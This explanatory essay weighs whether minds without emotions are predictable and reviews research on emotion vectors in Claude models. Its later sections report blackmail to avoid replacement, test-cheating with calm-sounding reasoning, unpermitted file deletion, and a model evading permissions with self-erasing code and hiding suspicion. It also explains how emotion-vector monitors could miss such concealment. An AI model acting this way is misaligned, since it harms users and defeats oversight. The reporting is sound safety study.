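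Strong empathy does not always make people helpful. According to *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, people who feel emotions intensely and cannot regulate them tend to become distressed, while those who regulate them well are more likely to feel concern. For example, a nurse who finds a patient's pain unbearable may leave the room instead of helping.

Christov-Moore and colleagues have a stronger case about manipulation. A machine that can predict what would comfort you can also predict what would frighten you into buying insurance. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate each other or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was the more persuasive side in 64 per cent of the debates that were not a draw. Having this information made GPT-4 better at changing people's minds, whether or not the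 change was good for them.

A machine with good insight into people needs something that makes it take their interests into account, but this need not be a feeling. In the investment game, guilt is a number in a formula. An agent with a guilt of 0.6 returns half the money, and a program could use the same number. But the game measures everyone's interests in pounds, and nobody has a formula for how much a lie harms the person who believes it.

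## Whether people could understand and predict a mind without emotions

People also have to work out what machines will do. A nurse who shares a corridor with a robot needs to know whether it is about to move, and a company that lets an AI system run its accounts needs some idea of how it will behave when money is short. The argument that a mind without emotions would leave them both guessing runs roughly as follows:

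1. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place.
2. This works because they have much the same emotions. You know what an insult will do to a colleague because you know what it does to you.
3. A mind without emotions gives this method nothing to work on.
4. So people could neither understand such a mind nor predict what it would do.

This reconstruction combines the work of writers who each make only part of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to stating the first two premises in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of their online supplement. They say that humans evolved to predict other humans by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works better when the two are alike. But they conclude that people should stop using this method on machines.

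Murray Shanahan comes closest to concluding that a mind without emotions would be hard to predict. In the abstract of his talk *Minds Like Ours*, he says that an AI engineered from first principles would reach its goals in ways "hard to predict, and therefore hard to control". He worries that it would find unfamiliar methods and might redesign itself, but he does not say that a lack of emotion would make it unpredictable. As an alternative, he describes making AI human-like, perhaps by basing it on the brain, though such a machine might be able to suffer.

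In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) gives a broader reason for the third step. He cites Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it, because understanding depends on a shared form of life, which includes biology, values and culture. He asks how much harder to understand an AI far beyond human ability would be.

Understanding a creature can mean seeing things from its point of view or knowing what it will do. We may well be unable to see things from the point of view of a mind without emotions. We can't see things from a bat's point of view either, but we know that it will come out at dusk to look for insects. Similarly, zookeepers don't share a lion's form of life, but they know not to walk into its enclosure at feeding time. Anyone who has to live or work beside a machine mostly needs to know what it will do.

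The first two premises are only partly true. People also predict one another from what they have learned, as the midwife who has never had a child does. And imagining yourself in another's place leads to badly wrong predictions when the other is unlike you. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of old pulp magazine covers on which bug-eyed aliens carry off beautiful women. The artists presumably found the women attractive and did not ask why a giant insect would. Yudkowsky and Soares think people make the same mistake when they predict that AI systems will take revenge for years of unpaid work.

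### Predicting from goals

Dennett, who told the story of the three robots and the bomb, also described how to predict a mind without sharing its feelings. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) sets out three ways to predict a chess computer. From the physical stance, you trace what the electricity does. This is hopeless for a whole game, but it tells you what will happen if the computer is not plugged in. From the design stance, you work out what its program will do. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for this, even for their designers. That leaves the intentional stance, in which you ask what it would be rational for the machine to do, given its goals and the information it has.

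Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turns the intentional stance into a recipe:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

If a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, you can predict which way it will go from what it believes and wants. Dennett says this method also works on birds, fish and even clams, which stay shut until they are "convinced" that danger has passed. People can use it without feeling what the animal feels.

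He also applied it to imaginary creatures on another planet. If natural selection had shaped them, an observer could work out what was dangerous or useful to them, and from that what they probably wanted. The observer would have to assume only that they perceived things and acted rationally, not that they shared any human "attitudes, hopes, foibles, pleasures, or outlooks".

This answers the argument from shared emotion fairly well, but the third step of the recipe, working out what the agent wants, is harder to apply to a machine than to a mouse. Dennett's starting list of human wants includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, which the observer wants too. For his aliens, the observer can infer the list from natural selection. An AI system has neither a human body nor that kind of history. Knowing what its developers rewarded in training helps, but the machine may have learned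 to want something slightly different, as in Byrnes's imagined case of a machine that makes films of happy people.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably not" to the title question of *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* and recommend a similar approach. They say that people should ask what behaviour a powerful AI needs in order to succeed, rather than picture it as a human or a runaway lawnmower. Someone playing against a strong chess program, for example, would ask which move would make the program most likely to win.

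They add that treating an AI as human is no more valid when it has learned to imitate people. That seems too strong. If a language model has learned to predict what people write, asking what a person would write is often a good way to predict what the model will write. Their warning applies better to the model's ultimate goals, which its conversation may not reveal.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

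People who know a mind's goal can often predict the outcome of its actions better than the actions themselves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player can only guess that each man will make the best move the weak player can see, so the guess is the same for both. But the weak player can still predict that Kasparov will win.

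Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you are confident enough of arriving to get into the car. To be that confident, you need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the roads.

Kasparov's games against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue show both the value and the limits of this kind of prediction. In 1989 he said no machine would ever beat him. In the first game of their 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn in a way he thought no computer would, and he lost. He then worked out that the program calculated well when it had a definite goal, such as winning a piece or attacking the king, and played aimlessly when it didn't. He avoided giving it such a goal and won the match.

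Yudkowsky and Soares say we can be sure that Deep Blue had no passion for chess, because people fully understood its code. So by studying its priorities, Kasparov learned to predict an opponent without emotions well enough to beat it. But he lost to Deep Blue the following year. Everyone knew that its moves were aimed at winning, but knowing this did not enable him to stop it.

### What a hidden mood does to a prediction

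Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put this sort of reasoning into mathematical form. They proposed that people assume others plan more or less rationally, and work backwards from what someone does to what that person wants. An earlier version of the model, in *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (2005), accounted for several inferences that babies make before they can talk and matched adults' predictions in an experiment.

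Models of this kind need a rule for how likely an agent is to take each action. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes it in terms of cost, but it comes to the same thing in terms of value:

chance of an action = exp(β × its value) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) for all the actions

Here exp(3) means 2.718 cubed, or about 20.1. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β rises, it makes fewer mistakes.

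Suppose a robot in a care home has to take lunch to a resident. It can use the main corridor, go round by the garden, or wait in the kitchen. If β is 1, the chances are:

| Action | Value | exp(value) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 20.1 | 84.4% |
| Garden | 1 | 2.7 | 11.4% |
| Wait | 0 | 1.0 | 4.2% |

A nurse who knows these values will expect the robot to use the corridor, and will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If the robot were better at choosing, with a β of 2, she would be right 98 per cent of the time. So a more competent machine can be easier to predict, if you know its goal and can tell which action best serves it.

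A robot with moods might be calm half the time, with the values in the table, and anxious the other half. When anxious, it wants to avoid people, so waiting is worth 3 and the corridor is worth 0. If the nurse cannot tell which mood it is in, she has to average the two cases. The robot then has a 44.3 per cent chance of choosing the corridor and the same chance of waiting, so her best guess will be wrong more often than right.

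This example is slightly extreme, because anxiety completely reverses the robot's preferences. A milder mood would reduce the nurse's accuracy less. The mood also hurts her predictions because it is hidden. If the robot looked anxious when it was anxious, she would be right 84 per cent of the time again. A strong emotion that she could see might even make the robot easier to predict. If anxiety made waiting worth 6 instead of 3, she could predict with 99 per cent confidence that an anxious robot would wait.

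People's moods change what they value, and others use faces, voices and their own experience to work out which mood someone is in. Shared emotions help with this, but the problem is partly one that emotions create, and a machine with one steady set of values would not have it.

### When the goal is unknown

The nurse had an unrealistic advantage, because somebody had told her what the robot wanted. If nobody had, she could use the formula in reverse to infer its goal from its choice of route. Suppose she thinks the robot is equally likely to be taking lunch to the resident or going to recharge, and the charger is beyond the garden. A robot going to recharge would value the garden at 3 and the corridor at 1. If she sees it go through the garden, the odds that it wants to recharge are 84.4 to 11.4, a probability of about 88 per cent. If it makes the same choice again in the same circumstances,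 the probability rises to about 98 per cent.

She can also be wrong about what the robot believes. A robot that waits in the kitchen may not want to deliver lunch, or may think the corridor is blocked. For this reason, the model in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers goals and beliefs together.

The method works only if the right goal is on the list it considers. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), an observer in a game tries to work out which wizard holds an amulet. The researchers set β to 0.5 in advance for all four experiments and did not adjust it to fit what people did. The game has few enough possibilities for the program to check every combination of goal and belief, but no such list exists in real life. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) notes that the computation needed to infer a goal exactly grows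 in proportion to the number of goals considered, so its model uses clues to suggest a few goals worth checking. When the letter i is stacked on an n, for instance, the model proposes that the goal might be to spell "pink".

Shared emotions do help here. You can guess what a stranger wants from a very short list because you want most of the same things yourself. But if a robot had a fear-like state that rose whenever its storage was nearly full, it would have a functional emotion, and you would learn nothing from that emotion until you knew what triggered it. So the middle reading is not enough for the argument from shared emotion, which needs the strong reading, in which the robot's emotions are close to human ones.

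Sometimes everything a machine does fits more than one goal. A robot that wants residents to have their lunch and one that wants staff to trust it with the key to the medicine cupboard will both deliver trays while anyone is watching. If a nurse starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely, watching a thousand deliveries will not change her estimate. Shared emotions would not protect her from this problem. A man who does a widow's gardening for a year to get at her savings may have nearly all the feelings she has, and she could still mistake him for a kind neighbor.

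Finally, a capable machine may find a method that never occurs to the observer. If the lunch robot has a fourth option worth 6, calling the resident on the intercom and telling her to fetch her own lunch, it will choose that option about 94 per cent of the time and use the corridor less than 5 per cent of the time. The nurse was right that the resident would get her lunch, just as you would be right about arriving at the airport. But the nurse would have objected to the method, especially if the resident had a broken hip. Dennett anticipated most of these problems in 1971, when he wrote that his predictions could fail if the observer did not know the machine's goals or information, if no single move was best, or if the machine was better than the observer at finding the best move.

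All of these failures come from unknown goals and superior ability, not from a lack of emotion. A machine with emotions could have such goals and ability too.

The same distinction applies to a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI researcher, who told the Guardian in October 2026, "Now we're creating alien beings", and thought people had only a couple of years to adapt. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton was answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. In the remarks Constantin quotes, Hinton worries about AI agents going rogue and taking over, not about missing emotions. Elsewhere he has proposed building AI that cares about people, which is mainly a proposal about control. "Alien" is a fair description of something with an unfamiliar origin and possibly unfamiliar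 aims, but being alien does not by itself make a mind opaque. Dennett's aliens were predictable once you knew what was good for them.

### Robots that show what they are about to do

Even if people can predict what a robot will do from its goals, they may not have time to do so when its metal arm is swinging towards them. Takayama, Dooley and Ju point out in *Expressing Thought* (2011) that a robot usually keeps still while it plans a movement and then starts suddenly. Even robotics researchers have mistaken a planning robot for an idle one and narrowly avoided being hit. Film animators are practised at making characters' intentions obvious, so the team, which included a Pixar animator, tested whether animation techniques would help.

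In an online study, 273 people watched animations of a robot called PR2 attempting four jobs: opening a door, delivering a drink, showing someone into a room, and asking for help to plug itself in. Some people saw the robot show forethought, for example by looking around the door handle and scratching its head before reaching for the handle. Others saw only the necessary movements. The clips stopped before the robot did the job, and viewers wrote down what they thought it was trying to do and how sure they were.

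| | No forethought | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of their answer (out of 7) | 5.20 | 5.69 |
| Found the robot appealing (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.83 |
| Found it approachable (out of 7) | 4.54 | 5.05 |

Forethought made people surer of their answers, but the researchers found no significant improvement in accuracy. Accuracy depended far more on the robot's job. Viewers were right about the door 84 per cent of the time but about showing someone into a room only 29 per cent, perhaps because a picture of a robot facing a door more or less shows the answer. The scoring was also crude. An answer about the drink counted as right only if it contained "serve" or "deliver", so "hand him a drink" would have counted as wrong.

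Viewers then saw whether the robot succeeded. In some versions it rolled away briskly after a success and slumped off slowly after a failure. Viewers rated how smart the robot seemed at 4.72 out of 7 when it reacted and 3.86 when it didn't. Succeeding at the job made almost exactly the same difference to the ratings.

The displays made people like the robot more, think it was smarter and feel more confident that they understood it, but there was no clear sign that they understood it better. Such confidence could be dangerous around heavy machinery if it isn't matched by understanding. However, the experiment did not test whether people could tell when the robot was about to move, which was the safety problem that Takayama and colleagues began with. They recommended that later studies show each clip only once and measure how quickly people interpret it.

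*Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of 27 articles, is more positive, concluding that these techniques help people understand a robot's intentions and state. This is broader evidence than one online experiment, but it does not show that emotion is responsible. For example, a robot can help people predict a left turn by looking left first, whether or not it has emotions.

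### Showing an emotion and having one

An animator produced all the happiness and disappointment shown in the PR2 clips. A robot can also have an internal state that changes what it does, whether or not it shows that state. Discussions of "emotional robots" often fail to distinguish emotional displays from internal states, but the difference matters a lot to someone trying to predict the robot.

*Emotion-Driven Architecture for Human-Robot Interaction* (Righi, 2025) describes BlackWing, a robot that performs improvised theatre with an actor. It has a wing and a head but no human-like face. Its software tracks the level of each of eight emotions, and events such as a caress, a blow or a loud noise raise or lower these levels. The robot's personality affects how easily it expresses an emotion and how long the emotion lasts, and a longer-term mood biases all of this. When an emotion passes its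 threshold, the robot shows it through movement and sound. A user study provided what Righi calls preliminary evidence that people could tell the expressions apart.

Righi wanted BlackWing to react differently to similar situations because this makes improvisation more believable. Such variation is useful in an actor but undesirable in a forklift truck. As with the anxious lunch robot, you can't predict BlackWing's behavior from the situation alone, so you depend on reading its expressions correctly.

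A false display of emotion is worse than no display. If the lunch robot had no moods but its makers gave it an anxious face to win sympathy, people who believed the face would expect the robot to wait in the kitchen, and they would be correct about 4 per cent of the time.

But leaving expressions out has a cost too. Scheutz, in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, imagines a robot helping an elderly woman out of bed. She winces with pain and the robot carries on with a blank face. It does not need empathy to lift her safely, but she may well conclude that it doesn't care, because people treat a lack of expression as an expression. Scheutz thinks designers are therefore in a dilemma:

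- If the robot shows no emotion, people will take it for indifference and may be hurt.
- If it displays emotions it does not have, people may become attached to something that cannot return their affection, and it could exploit them.
- If it has genuine emotions, it may suffer.

Scheutz considers genuine emotions the lesser evil, partly because they would at least make a two-way bond possible. He doubts that designers can stop people from getting attached to robots, since people get attached even to robot vacuum cleaners.

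He is probably right about the attachment, but making a robot that can suffer is a drastic way to prevent a misunderstanding. The woman in the bed mainly needs the robot to notice that she is in pain and move more gently. Scheutz himself says that a machine can recognise people's emotions without having any. The robot could slow down and truthfully tell her that it has, which would be useful. She might still find it cold, and that matters for someone who sees more of the robot than of her family, but finding it cold is different from not knowing what it will do next.

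Scheutz also uses an example to suggest how an internal state could make a robot easier to read. Two robots follow walls. The first has a part of its program that switches on near a wall and keeps the robot at a fixed distance from it. The second has only tendencies to go forward and to turn away from obstacles, which together happen to take it along the wall. An engineer who wants a light to come on whenever the robot is following a wall can easily wire it to that part of the first robot. The second has no such part, so the engineer would have to work out from its other activity when it was following a wall.

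In the same way, the designers of a robot with a single fear-like state could connect that state to a light or a face, and the display would accurately show the robot's state. This is an advantage of building in functional emotions. But a light could equally show that the robot is following a wall, which nobody calls an emotion, just as a car's indicator shows other drivers where the car is going. With a large language model, engineers have not built in a part labelled "fear", so researchers first have to find out whether the model contains anything of the kind before they can connect it to a display.

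## What emotion-like states do inside a language model

In April 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion concepts. They changed the model's choices by strengthening or weakening these patterns.

A model could pick up emotion-like patterns while it learns to predict human writing. Developers then train it to play a helpful assistant. They can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

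By the same reasoning, a model should also represent hunger, tiredness and physical discomfort. The researchers chose to study emotions because AI assistants often express enthusiasm or concern but rarely claim to have a body. One exception was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which once claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

### From stories to vectors

The researchers extracted the patterns, which they call emotion vectors, in five steps:

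1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud".
2. For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who feels that emotion. That makes 205,200 stories.
3. They fed the stories back into Claude and recorded its internal activity, skipping the first 49 tokens (words or parts of words) of each story because the emotion might not be clear yet.
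4. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
5. They removed the main patterns that also appear when Claude processes emotionally neutral conversations.

Real vectors are far longer, but the arithmetic can be shown with two numbers. Suppose Claude's activity averages (5, 2) during the "desperate" stories and (3, 3) over all the stories. The "desperate" vector is the difference, (2, −1). To measure how active the vector is at some moment, you multiply each number in Claude's activity by the matching number in the vector and add the results. Activity of (6, 1) scores 12 − 1, or 11, while average activity scores 6 − 3, or 3. To steer the model towards desperation, you add the vector to its activity while it runs. Average activity then becomes (5, 2), the same as the average during the "desperate" stories.

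### What the vectors respond to

In ordinary documents, each vector was most active on passages that showed the matching emotion. The vectors might only have been detecting emotional words, so the researchers also changed a message's meaning while keeping nearly all its words. In one test, a user says they have taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, with the dose ranging from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

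In another message, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants more tablets. The "terrified" vector was more active when the user had taken 8,000 milligrams than when they had taken 1,000. The user was equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger rather than the user's mood. This looks like the appraisal that the functional definition of emotion requires.

The researchers then looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors differ most. The first correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second with ratings of arousal at 0.66. Anthropic treats this as a check on the method and not a great surprise, since even a simple program that turns words into numbers might give a similar result. Hollowell (2026) tested this idea on Google's Gemma 2 in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. The fixed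 numbers that Gemma assigns to each token, before it does any processing, gave a valence correlation of 0.48. This map of emotions is therefore weak evidence that a model has emotions, and the effects on behaviour matter much more.

### Making an option look better

The first behavioural experiment tested Claude's preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They turned the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players by who beats whom. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

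Claude tended to prefer activities that activated positive emotion vectors. Across the 64 activities, the correlation between a vector's activation and Claude's preference was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". The wording of the descriptions could have produced these correlations by coincidence, so the researchers added an emotion vector while Claude processed half of the descriptions and left the other half unchanged. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the preference scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over an equally rated alternative half the time, it would now choose that activity about 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" vector, or 15 per cent with the "hostile" one.

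They tested 35 vectors this way. The more closely a vector had tracked Claude's preferences before it was added, the more adding it shifted them, with a correlation of 0.85.

This is rather like Damasio's somatic marker, because a good or bad state attached to an option changes how attractive it is. But Claude was only answering a questionnaire, and a plain numerical score for each activity could have the same effect.

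The link between preference and pleasant emotion is also less general than it first looked. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic ran the same correlations on four other Claude models with a different set of tasks. Preferred tasks were associated with high arousal in all four (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43), but hardly at all with valence (−0.14 to 0.22). For Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was one of the emotions most closely associated with preferred tasks. Anthropic attributes this to the models' preference for hard problems and people in difficult circumstances. A surgeon may likewise prefer an emergency to paperwork without finding the emergency pleasant.

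### Blackmail

In the next experiment, Claude played Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials across a set of scenarios like this, but the released version rarely does.

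The "desperate" vector first became active when Claude processed the executive's emails, in which he begged a colleague to keep quiet. Its activation rose again as Claude worked out its reply, noted that only seven minutes remained, and decided on blackmail. It returned to normal when Claude went back to routine emails.

Steering showed that the vectors affected the decision:

| Change to Claude's activity | What happened |
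|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More blackmail |
| More "calm" | Less blackmail |
| Moderately more "angry" | More blackmail |
| Much more "angry" | Claude told the whole company about the affair |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |

Goldenberg and Gross report that the rate of blackmail rose from 22 to 72 per cent when the researchers steered the model towards desperation and away from calm, and fell to zero when they steered it the other way. Steering away from calm also produced some extreme messages, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

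The result for anger most resembles human behavior. A very angry Claude revealed the affair to everyone, which made its own threat worthless. People similarly act against their own interests when they turn down money to punish a stingy offer. The result for nervousness suggests that something like fear had been restraining the model.

### Cheating on impossible tests

Reward hacking means meeting the letter of a test or goal while defeating its purpose. To study it, the researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first attempt was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists.

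Activation of the "desperate" vector was low at the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when Claude considered cheating, and subsided when the shortcut passed. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the vector made cheating much more common, and adding "calm" made it rarer. Glover (2026) reports a 14-fold increase from "desperate" in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*. Annaswamy reports a rise from roughly 5 per cent to nearly 70 per cent in *The Method Actors*, which is the same ratio.

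Claude's tone while cheating depended on which vector the researchers had changed. With less calm, it wrote outbursts in capital letters, wondered whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrated when the tests passed. With more desperation, its cheating increased by the same amount, but its written reasoning was sometimes so composed and methodical that someone reading only the text would not have noticed anything wrong.

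These composed cheats came from a model that researchers had tampered with, so they show that calm text can accompany a highly active "desperate" vector, but not how often it does in normal use. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic says the model's text often does match its vectors when it keeps failing. In one session, a faulty tool returned nothing, and the model tried 847 times to get round the problem, writing "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, then the "desperate" vector built up, and the "sorry" vector rose at the end while the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

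### Relaxed and destructive

The blackmail and coding results suggest that calm is the safe state for a model, but another experiment with Mythos Preview gave nearly the opposite result.

An early version of that model sometimes did destructive things without permission while working on people's code, such as deleting files or overwriting another programmer's work. Anthropic took records of real sessions, cut them off just before the damage, and had the model continue with different vectors added. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" vector made the model less likely to pause to reason and more likely to do the damage. Adding "frustration" or "paranoia" had the opposite effect. In sessions without added vectors, positive vectors were also more active, on average, just before destructive actions.

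Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected. It suspects that positive emotion pushes the model to act at once, while negative emotion makes it hesitate and consider the risks.

The two sets of results can both be right, because the models, vectors and temptations all differed. Similarly, a relaxed person may be less likely to cheat in an exam but more likely to delete the wrong folder. Together, the results show that a calm model is not necessarily a safe one. They also show how hard it is to predict these effects from human psychology, since few people would have guessed that frustration makes a programmer more careful.

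### Emotion or situation?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the model may instead represent features of its situation, such as how many options it has left, whether anyone is watching, and whether it can undo a mistake. Desperate people in stories are also running out of options, so a vector that averages those stories would pick up both the desperation and the lack of options. Adding the vector might simply make the model act as a character with no way out would.

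Some of the evidence fits this well. Anthropic found that adding a vector for "paranoia" to Mythos Preview made it think more and take fewer destructive actions. Vectors for "perfectionist" and "cautious", which are personality traits rather than emotions, had the same effects. Perhaps all three make the model act as if it were in a situation where care is normal.

Peiris's other arguments are weaker. Peiris argues that if desperation really caused the cheating, the steered model should have sounded desperate, but people can be desperate and sound composed. Another argument concerns a session in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. "Desperate" rose as the model struggled and fell when it settled for a trivial case, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris thinks satisfaction makes no sense here because the model had achieved nothing, but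 people are often satisfied with wrong answers because they think the answers are right.

The two interpretations also overlap more than Peiris allows. A judgement that no options remain is an appraisal, and an appraisal is part of a functional emotion. If that judgement then makes a model take risks it would otherwise avoid, much of what makes up desperation is already present.

The difference matters most when a model is hiding something. In one episode Mythos Preview got round its permissions with code that erased itself, and in another it widened a margin of error so that its answer would look less suspicious. Anthropic studied these episodes with a second tool, which finds directions in the model's activity without concepts chosen in advance, and found active patterns for concealment and avoiding suspicion. It did not report how active the emotion vectors were, which Peiris suggests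 checking. If they were flat while the concealment patterns were strongly active, a monitor that relied on emotion vectors would miss some of the behaviour people most want to catch.

### Concepts or states?

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude has functional emotions. Brain scans show that fear looks different from person to person and from one occasion to the next, so a single consistent "fear" vector seems to them more like the concept of fear, which you can use to follow a horror film, than like being afraid.

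This is a reasonable suspicion, but the consistency comes partly from the method. Averaging the patterns from 1,200 stories would give a single direction even if the patterns differed somewhat from story to story.

Their second, more important objection is that Claude's vectors affect only what it writes next, as any other part of the context does, and do not produce the wider, lasting changes that fear does.

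In the Mythos Preview experiment, the "peaceful" vector made the model less likely to deliberate before acting. This changed how the model reached its decision as well as the words it chose, which is one of the changes Goldenberg and Gross ask for. Nobody has yet shown that the vectors also narrow attention or alter what the model remembers, so the evidence supports only part of the functional definition. The researchers also held the vector in place throughout, whereas an emotion has to last by itself.

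Claude's emotion-like states probably don't last. Anthropic found that the emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is most relevant to the passage Claude is processing or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors track the widow's emotions, and may reflect Claude's own situation again when the story ends. The researchers found no persistent activity that amounts to a mood.

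The model can still carry emotion forward by using its earlier activity at each step. In one test, a user said their marriage had been either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then described an anniversary party in words that were identical in both versions. The "happy" vector stayed slightly more active through the description when the marriage was good, and the gap grew large just before Claude replied. The bad news therefore still affected Claude a sentence later, but this is very different from a bad mood that lasts for hours.

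None of these findings show whether Claude feels anything. Anthropic says so in the original study, and adds in the later system card that the readings are not evidence about experience "in either direction". The same caution applies to the newer Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos* that Anthropic ran emotion vectors on it, and that its readings were happier than its predecessor's, with more joy and tranquillity. These readings describe the model's activity while it answered particular questions, and they can't distinguish a happy model from one that is good at writing a happy character.

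### The same patterns in other models

To check whether Claude is unusual, Hollowell followed Anthropic's method as closely as possible with a version of Gemma 2 27B trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. He had Claude write another 205,200 stories. The main direction again matched human ratings of valence, with a correlation of 0.72. A second direction matched arousal about as well as in Claude, but only in the later layers and only when all 171 emotions were included, so he doesn't count that result as replicated.

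van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller models and had each of them write a set of stories. At the best layer, the valence correlations were 0.76 and 0.83. For arousal, the result depended on who had written the stories. Both models reached more than 0.4 with one set and no more than about 0.2 with the other. Some of what looks like the emotional structure of a model may therefore come from the stories that researchers feed it.

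These studies make it likely that most language models represent emotion concepts and learn them by predicting human text. This supports the worry that such states are copies of what people wrote. Neither team tried steering, so the studies don't show that the vectors affect what those models do.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small models with vectors for anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise. They derived the vectors from events that members of the public had described, rather than from stories a model made up. They then tested the models in seven kinds of strategic game, including the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and a sealed-bid auction. They presented these as realistic scenarios based on two strategy games, Diplomacy and StarCraft II, and on people in various jobs.

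Emotion changed the models' choices, but inconsistently. Some models barely responded, and others moved in the opposite direction from people. The steering also may not always have produced the intended emotion. To check, the researchers steered one layer at a time and asked the model to pick its current emotion from a list. The intended emotion was the top answer for up to 29 of the 88 layers tested with anger, but for no more than seven with fear. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that "angry" means the same thing for a small model's decisions as for a person's.

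Glover tested Damasio's theory more directly, on a Google model small enough to run on a home computer. The model had to choose between a blue path, on which earlier travellers had come to harm, and a red path, which was safe. It had a strong bias towards blue. Glover compared four conditions, with 40 choices in each:

| What the model had | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| No memory of the paths | 20% |
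| A stored emotional state, added by steering | 22% |
| A written account of what had happened | 52% |
| Both | 80% |

Glover compares the model that had only the written account to a patient with vmPFC damage, who knows which choice is bad and makes it anyway. The emotional state had no effect by itself, but it made the knowledge more effective.

This is the closest anyone has come to giving a language model a somatic marker, and the result is striking. But a tiny model that can't overcome a bias toward blue is a poor stand-in for Elliot, who had a superior IQ. The steering was also so strong that about half the model's responses turned into unrelated stories. None of the four conditions added an equally strong vector with no emotional content. "Perfectionist" worked as well as "paranoia" in Mythos Preview, so it would be worth testing whether a vector like "careful" would also have moved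 the small model onto the red path.

### What emotional words explain

Anthropic concludes that people who refuse to use emotional words for these models will miss important behaviour. The desperation results support this, because someone who knew what repeated failure does to people, but nothing about the mathematics, could have guessed that Claude might cheat. The vectors' activity just before Claude began a reply also helped predict their activity during it, with a correlation of 0.87.

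This gives some support to the idea that people understand minds through shared emotion, since Claude learned its emotion concepts from us. But it shows only that human-like emotion concepts help people understand a model that has them, not that a model without them would be harder to understand. Human intuition also failed with the relaxed model that deleted files. When the desperate Claude cheated while writing in calm prose, nobody could have detected its desperation by imagining themselves in its place. The researchers knew about the desperation because they had induced it, and they could have measured it with a vector.

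The results are even weaker evidence on whether a decision-maker needs emotions. Steering shows that these states can change a decision, often for the worse. To show that Claude needs them, researchers would have to remove them and see whether it could still finish a long project. If it failed, they would have to check that they hadn't also removed its understanding of the people it was working for, because the same vectors represent both Claude's emotions and other people's.

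### Monitoring, honesty and training data

Anthropic draws three practical proposals from the study. The first is to monitor the vectors while a model is training or working, and to look more closely at its output when the vector for "desperate" or a state like panic spikes. The "desperate" vector can spike in many different situations, so monitoring it could catch problems that a list of specific dangers would miss.

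While training Mythos Preview, the company sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find badly framed tasks, which it then fixed. But an alarm for desperation would not have gone off when a relaxed model was about to delete someone's files, so it would work better as one alarm among several.

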